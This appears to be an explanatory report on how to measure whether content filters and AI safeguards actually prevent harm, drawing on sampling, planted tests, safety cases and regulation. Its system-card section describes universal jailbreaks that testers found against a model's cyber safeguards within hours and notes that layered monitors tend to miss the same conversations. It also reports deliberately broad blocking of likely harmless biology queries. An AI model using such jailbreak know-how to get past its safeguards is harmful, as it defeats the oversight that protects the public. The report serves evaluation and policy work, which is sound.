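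Accounts differ on how OpenAI decided against a referral. *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, but that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. The parts of his statement that Bond quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

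The right fix depends on why OpenAI didn't call the police. If the reviewers thought the case fell below the threshold, a lower threshold might have changed the decision. If they wanted to call the police and somebody overruled them, new criteria alone wouldn't help much.

### The new threshold

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under its more flexible criteria "if it were discovered today". Those criteria can cover a user who has not mentioned a target, method or date.

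She said the work with outside experts on the criteria took place "several months ago", which could mean before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect and had not received an answer. The date matters because a new threshold does not affect old cases unless someone reopens them. If the change came in late 2025, OpenAI could have rechecked its recent bans and referred this account before February. Osman reported that in March 2026 Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

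OpenAI also had the benefit of hindsight when it wrote that it would refer the account, and it had strong reasons to say so. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 file with a few hundred other old cases, hide the outcomes, and ask reviewers who don't recognise any of the cases which ones they would refer under the new criteria. That would also show how many harmless people they would refer to the police.

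Outsiders can't run such a test, because they don't have the chats. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its interactions with the attacker, and in September ordered it to hand over the records. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Logic reported on 4 December that an American judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in the lawsuits, so more may become public soon.

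Even a referral in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had to take it seriously, find her and do something whose effect lasted eight months. They might have got her treatment or kept her away from guns, or they might have spoken to her once, found no crime and closed the file. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that properly assessing threats "could prevent tragedies". That is a reasonable hope, but nobody can say how likely a referral was to have prevented this attack.

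### Why two cases can't give a failure rate

The two cases prove that a company can detect a dangerous user, warn or ban them, and still not prevent the harm. But they can't show how often safeguards fail, because the public learned of them only when somebody died. A teenager who calls a helpline on ChatGPT's advice and recovers has no reason to sue, so no lawsuit would make that success public.

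Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI banned 1,000 users for violent content without telling the police. If one of them later attacked somebody, the failure rate was 0.1%, and it would have been hard to pick that person out from the other 999. If 50 of them did, the rate was 5%, and the threshold for telling the police was badly wrong. The Tumbler Ridge case is compatible with either rate. To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to publish the number of such bans, and somebody would have to find out what the users did next.

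Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 150,000 of every 100 million. Anyone reading Adam's chats now knows what happened to him, but at the time OpenAI would have had to pick him out from all those users. Still, hindsight is a weaker excuse in his case than in Tumbler Ridge. Hundreds of flags on a 16-year-old's account, becoming more frequent over several months, should stand out even among that many users, provided that the system counted flags by user. OpenAI could also have responded without involving the police, so a false alarm would have done less harm.

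### The cost of telling the police more often

Lower thresholds catch more attackers, but each additional attacker caught usually takes more referrals. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and ten belong to people who will attack somebody. The company refers 200 users under a strict rule, including four of the ten, and 2,000 under a looser rule, including seven. This pattern is typical of any rule that picks the clearest cases first.

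| Rule | Users referred | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 7 | 286 |
| Difference | 1,800 | 3 | 600 |

If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the looser rule prevents one or two more attacks a year, but it also means reporting 1,797 more people who were not going to attack anyone. Whether this is worth it depends largely on what the police do. A brief phone call to each person would be a small burden to impose to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. Sending armed officers to their doors, or keeping them in custody for weeks like the Brazilian farmer, would be a much larger one. With more reports, the police would also have less time for each.

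In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues against lowering the threshold for police referrals. He accepts that in hindsight a referral would have been better than a ban alone, but thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. He warns that low standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same logic would extend to emails and text messages. A lower threshold can harm safety as well as privacy, because people who fear a referral may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, or move to one that nobody monitors.

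Others put more weight on the lack of rules. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers two weeks after the attack to bring chatbots under Canada's planned online harms law. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that restricting who may use a chatbot doesn't settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. Such rules would be compatible with much of Geist's argument, since a law could set a common threshold without setting a low one.

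Geist proposes judging the process, but he recognises that outsiders can't see it. He wants companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and to publish yearly totals of their reports to the police. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in one quarter of 2026 is a step in that direction, but such a total would have left out the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because OpenAI reviewed her account and decided not to refer it. Readers would also need the number of users whom OpenAI considered for referral but only banned.

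## Methods that can estimate what a safeguard prevented

A company can estimate how much harm its safeguards prevented, but only with evidence that the safeguards themselves don't produce. It can read unflagged conversations and plant test cases to learn how much misuse gets through. To estimate what would have happened without a safeguard, it has to compare people or requests subject to the safeguard with similar ones that weren't. It also has to find out whether the users it blocked succeeded another way.

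### Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations

The invented chatbot from earlier had 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Its filter flagged 2,000 of them, 700 correctly, and left 998,000 unflagged. To estimate how many harmful attempts the filter missed, the company picks 10,000 unflagged conversations at random and pays reviewers to read them. Suppose they find three harmful ones. Then:

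- Missed attempts ≈ 998,000 × 3/10,000 ≈ 300
- Recall ≈ 700/(700 + 300) = 70%

Both estimates happen to be right, but they are based on only three harmful conversations, and another random sample of 10,000 could easily have contained one or six. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this chance variation, runs from about 62 to 875 missed attempts, so recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 92%.

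Reading more conversations narrows the interval, but slowly. If reviewers read 100,000 and found 30 harmful ones, the interval would be about 200 to 430 missed attempts, and recall would be between 62% and 78%. At two minutes per conversation, that would take more than 3,300 hours instead of 330.

For rarer harms, a random sample of this size is almost useless. Suppose the filter missed only ten requests for help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain none of them about nine times in ten, and a company that found none could not rule out that the filter had missed as many as 370. Torabi (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describes this problem at a large social network, where for some rules only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 is a violation. On many days the network's reviewers find no violations,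 so the network reports the upper end of the range instead of a misleading zero.

The company can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by reviewing a larger share of the conversations that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just too low for a flag, and 270 of the 300 missed attempts are among them. If reviewers read 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 978,000, they will find about 68 harmful conversations instead of three. Each one found in the high-scoring group represents four conversations (20,000/5,000), and each one in the other group represents about 196. This *stratified* sample roughly halves the typical error. Most of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring group, where each harmful conversation found adds about 196 to the estimate.

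*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest runs every day. The system is more likely to pick posts with many views and high risk scores, and it corrects for this by weighting each post based on its chance of selection. Samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as those chosen by views alone. In a simulation, making the risk scores much less accurate widened the confidence interval by 63% but did not bias the estimate. A language model labels the posts at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check some of its labels. Pinterest keeps the resulting prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can judge the method but not the results.

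Reviewers' mistakes matter most when harm is rare. If the chatbot's reviewers wrongly mark one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they will report about 13 harmful conversations in their random 10,000, ten of them false alarms. The company would then estimate 1,300 missed attempts and a recall of 35%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

*True rate* = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

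Here f is the share of harmless items that reviewers wrongly mark as harmful, and r is the share of harmful items they recognise. If r is 1 and f is 0.001, the true rate is (0.0013 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or about 0.0003, which brings the estimate back to 300. But if the company mistakenly believes that f is 0.0012, it will estimate only about 100. Asking a second person to reread the 13 conversations is probably safer than relying on this correction, and it takes little work.

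*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic used to try a version of random review on conversations with Claude. Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and Anthropic compared these ratings with its safety classifiers' flags for groups of similar conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they wrongly flagged job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. The comparison would not reveal a type of misuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed, and the tool isn't designed to find a single extreme case. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

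### Planting test cases

A company can also write harmful requests itself and send them through its live service, as security teams do with simulated attacks. Suppose it sends 200. The filter flags 130, reviewers confirm 110 of those, and the company blocks 90. The filter's recall on these tests is 65%, give or take about seven percentage points, but the company blocks only 45% of the requests. It loses 40 correct flags between the filter and the block, which testing the filter alone would not show.

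These percentages apply to real misuse only if the planted requests resemble it. Airports can check this for their own planted threats. Their X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared the results of 1.2 million of these tests at a European airport with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

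Officers found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the inserted pictures, so the picture tests overstated how well security worked. But officers who did better on the pictures also tended to do better on the real items, so the tests were useful for comparing officers. They were probably also useful for following performance over time, although scores rose over the four years and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from officers getting used to the pictures. An AI company could have the same problem if it trained its filter on old test cases and then reused them to test it.

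Outsiders can also plant test cases. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes 15 advertisements that the organisation submitted to Facebook before Brazil's presidential election and cancelled before anyone could see them. Fourteen contained disinformation, such as false claims of election fraud, and one was neutral. Facebook accepted eight of the 14. It held the other six and the neutral one because the account had not verified its identity.

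Facebook stopped 43% of the 14 disinformation advertisements, but it gave the same reason for stopping the neutral one, so the rejections may not show that it detected disinformation. A verified account might have got all 14 through, or Facebook might have rejected some of them at a later stage. The 43% is also very uncertain because the sample is so small, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 18% to 71%. Global Witness's *Exposing social media platforms failures to protect their users* describes ten similar investigations in six countries.

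Planted tests cost relatively little, but they cover only the kinds of misuse the testers thought of. A company also has to keep the tests out of its published totals and make sure nobody reports a fictional murder plot to the police. Like simulated attacks on a network, planted tests can't show whether blocked misuse moves elsewhere.

### Withholding a safeguard at random

The most direct way to learn what a safeguard prevents is to switch it off for a few randomly chosen cases and see what happens. The payments company Stripe has done this with its fraud filter. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains the method with invented numbers. A model scores a million card payments, and Stripe would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. Instead, it lets a random 5% of these, or 5,000, go through and waits for cardholders to dispute any they didn't make.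 It finds that 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent.

The filter's precision is therefore about 80%, and about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to be blocked, so recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. Of the 95,000 payments that Stripe blocked, an estimated 76,000 were fraudulent and 19,000 legitimate. A dashboard that reported "95,000 frauds prevented" would overstate the total by at least 19,000. The true number may be lower than 76,000, because a thief whose payment fails can try another shop.

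Manapat suggests letting through more of the payments that score just above 50 and very few of those near 100, which are almost certainly fraudulent. Each payment let through then counts as one divided by its chance of getting through, so a fraud that had a 1% chance counts as 100 frauds. He imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through. A larger budget gives a more precise estimate.

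Instead of taking protection away from anyone, a company can often delay a new safeguard for some users. It gives the safeguard to a random half of its users first, compares the two halves for a few weeks, and then gives it to everybody. A company can also run a new filter in shadow mode, as Pal and colleagues describe at Uber. It then knows which requests the filter would have blocked, and can follow what happened after those requests went through.

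Neither approach is acceptable for every harm. Suppose one in 1,000 blocked requests would otherwise lead to a death. To estimate that rate even roughly, a company might need to observe about 30 deaths, which would mean letting 30,000 dangerous requests through. The people who died would not have agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise a similar objection to randomly leaving harmful posts on social networks, and add that malicious users could exploit the gaps. Stripe's case is easier to defend because the damage is financial and the company can cap it.

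For severe harms, a company can compare two versions of a safeguard without switching either off. This shows which version works better but not how much either prevents. For social networks, TSPA, the trade body for moderation staff, suggests rerunning the algorithm that chooses what users see as if no posts had been removed. This estimates how many people would have seen each removed post without showing it to anyone. It should be more accurate than the engagement predictions that outside researchers used for Facebook, but it is complex and expensive. It also has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, where the harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

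### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Researchers can avoid withholding anything by comparing similar cases that fall just above and just below a filter's threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did in their study of deleted Facebook comments. They used only comments within 0.05 of the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to those closest to it. Facebook did not delete every comment above the threshold or spare every comment below it, because user reports and other systems also played a part. The researchers corrected for this:

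*Effect of a deletion* = change in later violations at the threshold ÷ change in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% just above it, and people just above it go on to commit 0.06 fewer violations each. The threshold changed the outcome for only half of the comments, so the effect of a deletion is 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. (The percentages are invented, but 0.12 is the reduction that the researchers found in the first week for people with no recent violations.)

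The reduction grew to 0.19 violations per person over 28 days. It was 0.28 for people with a recent violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, but this estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.07 to 0.48. Deletions had no clear effect on later violations in threads that already had more than 20 comments.

The comparison is easy for a company that keeps its scores, but it needs a lot of data close to the threshold. The first-week estimate used about 162,000 people. The comparison also fails if users can learn to score just below the threshold, or if another rule takes effect at the same score. It measures the effect only on borderline cases, which is its main limit. If a chatbot's filter blocks every request that scores 0.80 or more, blocking one that scores 0.99 may prevent much more harm than blocking one that scores 0.81, or much less if the user is more determined.

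### Comparing accounts with and without protection

Researchers can compare people who have a safeguard with people who don't, even when nobody has assigned it at random. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for Microsoft's business customers. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in.

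Many victims of a break-in change their password and tell nobody, so Microsoft had to estimate the number of break-ins. Its specialists reviewed a set of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They found 15,195 break-ins at accounts without the extra protection and 1,525 at accounts with it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of break-ins the specialists had seen. That share was about 2.6% for protected accounts, which implies roughly 59,000 break-ins in total (1,525/0.026). It was about 0.2% for unprotected accounts, which implies about 7.1 million.

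| | Estimated break-ins | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| With multifactor authentication | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without it | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The risk of a break-in was 99.22% lower for protected accounts. If they would otherwise have had the same risk as unprotected accounts, the protection prevented about 7.5 million break-ins in five months. A count of blocked logins could not have produced this estimate, because it doesn't show how many break-ins would have happened without the protection.

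However, customers chose whether to use multifactor authentication, so the accounts without it may not show what would have happened to the others had they gone unprotected. Customers who used it may also have had stronger passwords and more careful staff, which would explain some of the difference. Or they may have turned it on because attackers were especially interested in them, which would make it look less effective than it is.

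A second test in the same study largely avoids this problem. It covered 7,861 protected accounts that attackers had tried to enter with leaked passwords. The protection stopped 98.6% of the attacks. The attackers already had the right password, so careful habits can't explain much of the result, and most of these attacks would probably have succeeded without the second check. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's authentication app.

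Microsoft sells this kind of protection, but the effect is too large to dismiss easily. The total number of break-ins prevented is less certain than the benefit to each protected account, because an attacker who fails at one account may move on to an unprotected one.

### Following blocked users

Measuring displacement requires finding out what blocked users do next, which is easiest when they retry on the same service. The chatbot company could pick 100 blocked users at random and have reviewers read their later conversations, including those on other accounts it can link to them. In the worked example, this would reveal the 40 or so who reworded their request and succeeded, but not the 20 who succeeded elsewhere.

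Finding those 20 requires data from outside the company. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used panels of Americans who had agreed, for payment, to let the research company Nielsen track their internet use. Parler went offline on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, when interest in fringe politics was unusually high. A rise in visits to similar sites could therefore have had nothing to do with the shutdown. The researchers dealt with this by comparing Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites:

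*Effect of the shutdown* = change among Parler users − change among the comparison group

On phones, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 15.9 points. On computers, the first fell by 7.4 points and the second rose by 10.9. Neither panel showed a significant change in overall use of fringe sites, though Parler's own logs would have shown a near-total success.

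The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if Parler had stayed online, which is plausible because their use had moved in parallel beforehand. But the final comparison included only 344 Parler users, and it measured visits, not what people read or did. An AI company could commission a similar panel to see whether people go to another chatbot after a refusal, but the panel would have to be large to include enough people who attempt serious misuse.

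It isn't enough to know how many people move, because they may be more or less active afterwards:

*Share of activity displaced* = share of blocked users who move × (activity after moving ÷ activity before)

If a fifth of banned users move to another platform, 40% of the group's original activity continues there if they become twice as active, but only 10% if they become half as active. Activity seems to rise in some cases and fall in others. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* finds that members of two banned Reddit communities were generally less active after moving to Voat. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* cites earlier research in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active on Gab, another fringe network.

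Sometimes researchers can measure the harm itself instead of following users. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses of services that sell *DDoS attacks*, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. It seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the first group of sites came back, typically within a day, and that all of the second group did, typically within two. Still, the sites that returned had lost 80–90% of their visitors.

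Vu and colleagues used several independent records of attacks worldwide to estimate how many attacks the seizures prevented, which neither figure measures. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first seizures and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Even if the 20–40% fall had lasted all six weeks, it would have prevented only about 2–5% of a year's attacks.

The same paper describes a cheaper campaign whose effect would not show up in a count of seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for these services that using them is illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level while attacks on other countries kept rising, which suggests that the advertisements deterred people. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

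### What a report should hold before it says "prevented"

Davy argues that companies claiming their moderation is effective should publish evaluation metrics. Precision and recall are enough to support a claim about detection, but a claim of prevention also needs a comparison and some account of displacement. For a chatbot, it also needs an estimate of what share of completed attempts lead to harm, which was 5% in the worked example. The company's records don't contain this figure, but the company might be able to estimate it roughly from police cases or surveys of victims. If it can't, it should publish a range of results for different assumptions.

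| Word | Evidence the report should hold |
|---|---|
| Detected | How many flags a second check found correct, and an estimate of how many cases the system missed, with its range |
| Warned | How many different people saw the warning and, if the report says it worked, what similar people did without it |
| Blocked | Proof that the tool was enforcing its decisions, the number of people as well as requests, and the share of blocks that were mistakes |
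| Prevented | An estimate of the harm without the safeguard, the comparison behind it, a deduction for retries and moves to other services, and a range |

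## How the figures enter safety claims and audits

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released in July 2026. OpenAI rates all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The card supports this claim about prevention partly with a comparison of blocks and partly with tests of the misuse filter.

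### From a filter's score to a safety claim

OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. The rest of the card suggests that this doesn't mean ten times as many attacks now fail. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber conversations. If the tenfold rise came only from catching a larger share of the same attacks, the old filter would have caught about 8% of them. Yet OpenAI describes its monitor's performance as comparable to that of the previous model's monitor.

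Most of the extra blocks therefore probably come from a stricter standard for what to block. OpenAI says that it is being more conservative and that harmless users may notice, but it doesn't estimate how many of the extra blocks are mistakes.

Anthropic similarly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are likely harmless. This can be sensible if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, but it raises the number of blocks.

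The test of OpenAI's filter is more informative than the comparison of blocks. The filter first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A second AI model then reads them and blocks answers it classifies as high-risk. To test the filter, OpenAI collected borderline conversations from real use, cases its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not seen in practice. Experts checked them. The table gives the filter's recall on this test set.

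| What the filter checks | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI presents these figures as a test of whether the filter can *flag* high-risk activity. A flag from the second stage should normally lead to a block, but the card doesn't give the share of real misuse that the filter blocks after launch. OpenAI also reports the results without a false alarm rate or the size of the test set. It made the test difficult on purpose, so the filter may do better on ordinary misuse. But the test, like planted test cases, covers only misuse that somebody had noticed or imagined.

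The overall rates are higher than the separate rates for prompts and answers, so OpenAI apparently counts a conversation as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, together they would catch about 98.7% of the biology conversations and 94.9% of the cyber ones. The actual rates are lower, which suggests both checks tend to miss the same conversations. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raises the rate by less than one percentage point. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards could therefore badly underestimate how often an attack gets past all of them.

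Recall also depends on who writes the test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent GPT-5.6 Sol requests it thought the model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards refused 66.2% of them, far below the 94.8% in OpenAI's own biology test. SecureBio counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks by the safeguards, which should have raised its figure. The two organisations probably disagree about which requests should be refused. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful requests, but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

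Determined attackers can change the results even more. Without the filter, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the requests in OpenAI's usual test of severe biological misuse, but it refused only 10.3% of prompts on the same subject that other AI models had written to trick OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI correctly warns that these prompts don't represent real traffic, but a would-be attacker is also unlikely to send typical requests.

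The most useful evidence on such attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In every round of testing reported in the GPT-5.6 card, UK AISI found *universal jailbreaks* for cybersecurity, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. It often needed only hours to develop one. UK AISI had help that real attackers would lack, including access to the filter's reasoning and immediate feedback on its decisions. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

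OpenAI argues that one successful jailbreak isn't enough to cause severe harm, because that takes a chain of steps and its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. This argument is good for a jailbreak that works once but weaker for universal jailbreaks, some of which let UK AISI complete long tasks such as developing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of security flaws. OpenAI's own automated search also found a universal jailbreak. It succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but the second result applies only to that attack.

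Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI uses a method that is closer to measuring real use. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies with an automated system. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. These estimates are for the model without the filter. OpenAI could better estimate the filter's error rates on ordinary traffic by running it on the same replies and having experts check a sample of its decisions.

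### An argument from tests to remaining risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of helping with serious harm, or that the model is capable but safeguards keep the risk low. OpenAI needs the second kind for GPT-5.6 because it rates the models as highly capable in dangerous fields.

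*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer, following UK AISI's five-step principles for evaluating safeguards. The developer states which attackers and harms it is worried about, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence on whether they work, plans how to keep testing them after release, and explains why all this is enough.

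The tests measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests covering the steps towards, say, a serious cyberattack. Testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given time. An answer scores from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer doesn't ban testers during the main test, because bans would make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the testers' totals.

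An *uplift model* then turns effort into risk. It requires two further estimates, how long attackers are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time. In simplified form:

*Expected successes* = people who try × average chance of success in the time they are willing to spend

*Added risk* = expected successes with the safeguarded model − expected successes if the developer had not released it

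Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a serious attack. Half give up after one month and half after six. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success within one month | Chance of success within six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 6 |
| Safeguards that take one month to evade | 0% | 0.8% | 4 |
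| Safeguards that take five months to evade | 0% | 0.2% | 1 |

If the developer released the model without safeguards, six attacks a year would succeed. The stronger safeguards reduce that to one, but only 0.5 a year would succeed if the model weren't released at all. The developer could truthfully claim that its safeguards prevent five attacks a year, even though releasing the model doubles the number of successful attacks. Clymer and colleagues instead compare releasing the safeguarded model with not releasing it, and require the added risk to stay below a limit set in advance.

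A count of detections, however large, can't supply any of the numbers in the table, such as how long it takes to evade the filter, how long attackers persist or how often they succeed. It can help show that the developer keeps the safeguards running after release, which is a more modest part of the argument.

UK AISI's finding about GPT-5.6 is much closer to the figure required for the argument, because it estimates how long it takes to evade the safeguards. If ordinary attackers could also do so within hours, the expected number of successes in the example would be close to six. Ordinary attackers would probably take longer than the institute's experts, unless somebody shared a working jailbreak with them.

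One weakness of the argument is that its estimates of attackers' persistence and chances of success rely partly on surveys of experts, who have few real cases to learn from. The argument also assumes that the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as the attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Clymer and colleagues address some of this uncertainty by having the developer keep testing after release and forecast the risk a month ahead, leaving time to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit.

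AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* shows what can go wrong when a developer leaves out the middle steps of its argument. OpenAI released the product in 2025 and reported that the model's training prevented bad outputs for 88% and 97% of inputs on two test sets. It also reported a figure of 84% for its monitor. AI Lab Watch thought the weakest assumption was that users wouldn't be able to jailbreak the system persistently, and it doubted that bans would work. A test of how long banned users take to return, like the one Clymer and colleagues propose, would help settle whether bans work.

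### What an auditor can confirm

An auditor can ask three questions about a safeguard, which become progressively harder to answer.

| Question | What the auditor could examine for a chatbot's filter | Are the company's logs and files enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The written policy and the filter's settings | Usually |
| Did it operate? | Whether the filter ran all month, and what staff did about a sample of flags | Usually, if the logs are complete |
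| Did it achieve its purpose? | Missed attempts, mistaken blocks and what blocked users did next | No |

An auditor of the invented chatbot, whose filter flagged 2,000 conversations in a month, could pick 50 of the flags at random, confirm that staff had handled each one as the policy requires, and check that the filter had run every day. The company would pass both checks. The auditor would miss all 300 harmful attempts that the filter missed, because the sample came from the flags. The 180 blocked users who got what they wanted anyway wouldn't show up as failures either, because the company had handled their original requests correctly.

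The second question can also be misleading if the policy requires too little. If Ireland's health service had promised only to detect threats, its antivirus software would have passed in March 2021.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies shouldn't be the only ones to evaluate their products, because they have a commercial interest in confirming that a product is ready to launch. They cite aviation, medicines and financial auditing as industries that require independent checks. These checks test different things, though. A financial auditor mainly checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, which is similar to checking whether it counted its blocks correctly. Medicines go through trials before approval and are monitored for side effects afterwards, which is closer to checking whether a safeguard achieves its purpose.

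A company can also try to answer the third question by replaying a past failure. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". That incident had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and evaluations. The claim is better than a count because it names a specific harm and a counterfactual. An outside auditor could try to repeat the test, but would need to let the AI model react to each block, because a model that fails at one route may try another.

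### What the rules ask for

As Davy complained, the EU's Digital Services Act mostly requires platforms to report their activity, such as removals and appeals (Articles 15 and 24). The exception is Article 15(1)(e), which requires "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation. Davy argues that this requirement is too narrow and that the information platforms had provided under it was "essentially meaningless". Newer reports that include precision and recall may be an improvement, but a platform can get high recall by testing its system on easy cases.

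Davy traces the choice of figures to a 2020 questionnaire in which the European Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The list was very similar to the one that became law. Because the law itself specifies the figures, regulators can't easily replace them.

Articles 37 and 42 leave more room for questions about outcomes. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the law, including their duties to manage systemic risks. Article 42 requires further reports, including on those risks. Davy sees the risk reports as the most promising place to demand proof that moderation works, but finds that the reports and audits have so far rarely included measures that would let outsiders judge this. An auditor can therefore check that a platform has a process for managing a risk without testing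 how much the process reduces that risk.

The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and tell it about updates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes such a framework as a policy that sets out how a company manages risks and justifies why this keeps them acceptable. In principle, signatories must therefore make an argument about outcomes, which is more than the DSA's counts. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

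California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a similar framework that describes how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't directly require an outside evaluation. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

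| Rule | Activity | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 15 and 24 | Counts of removals, appeals and other actions | Indicators for automated tools only | Not required |
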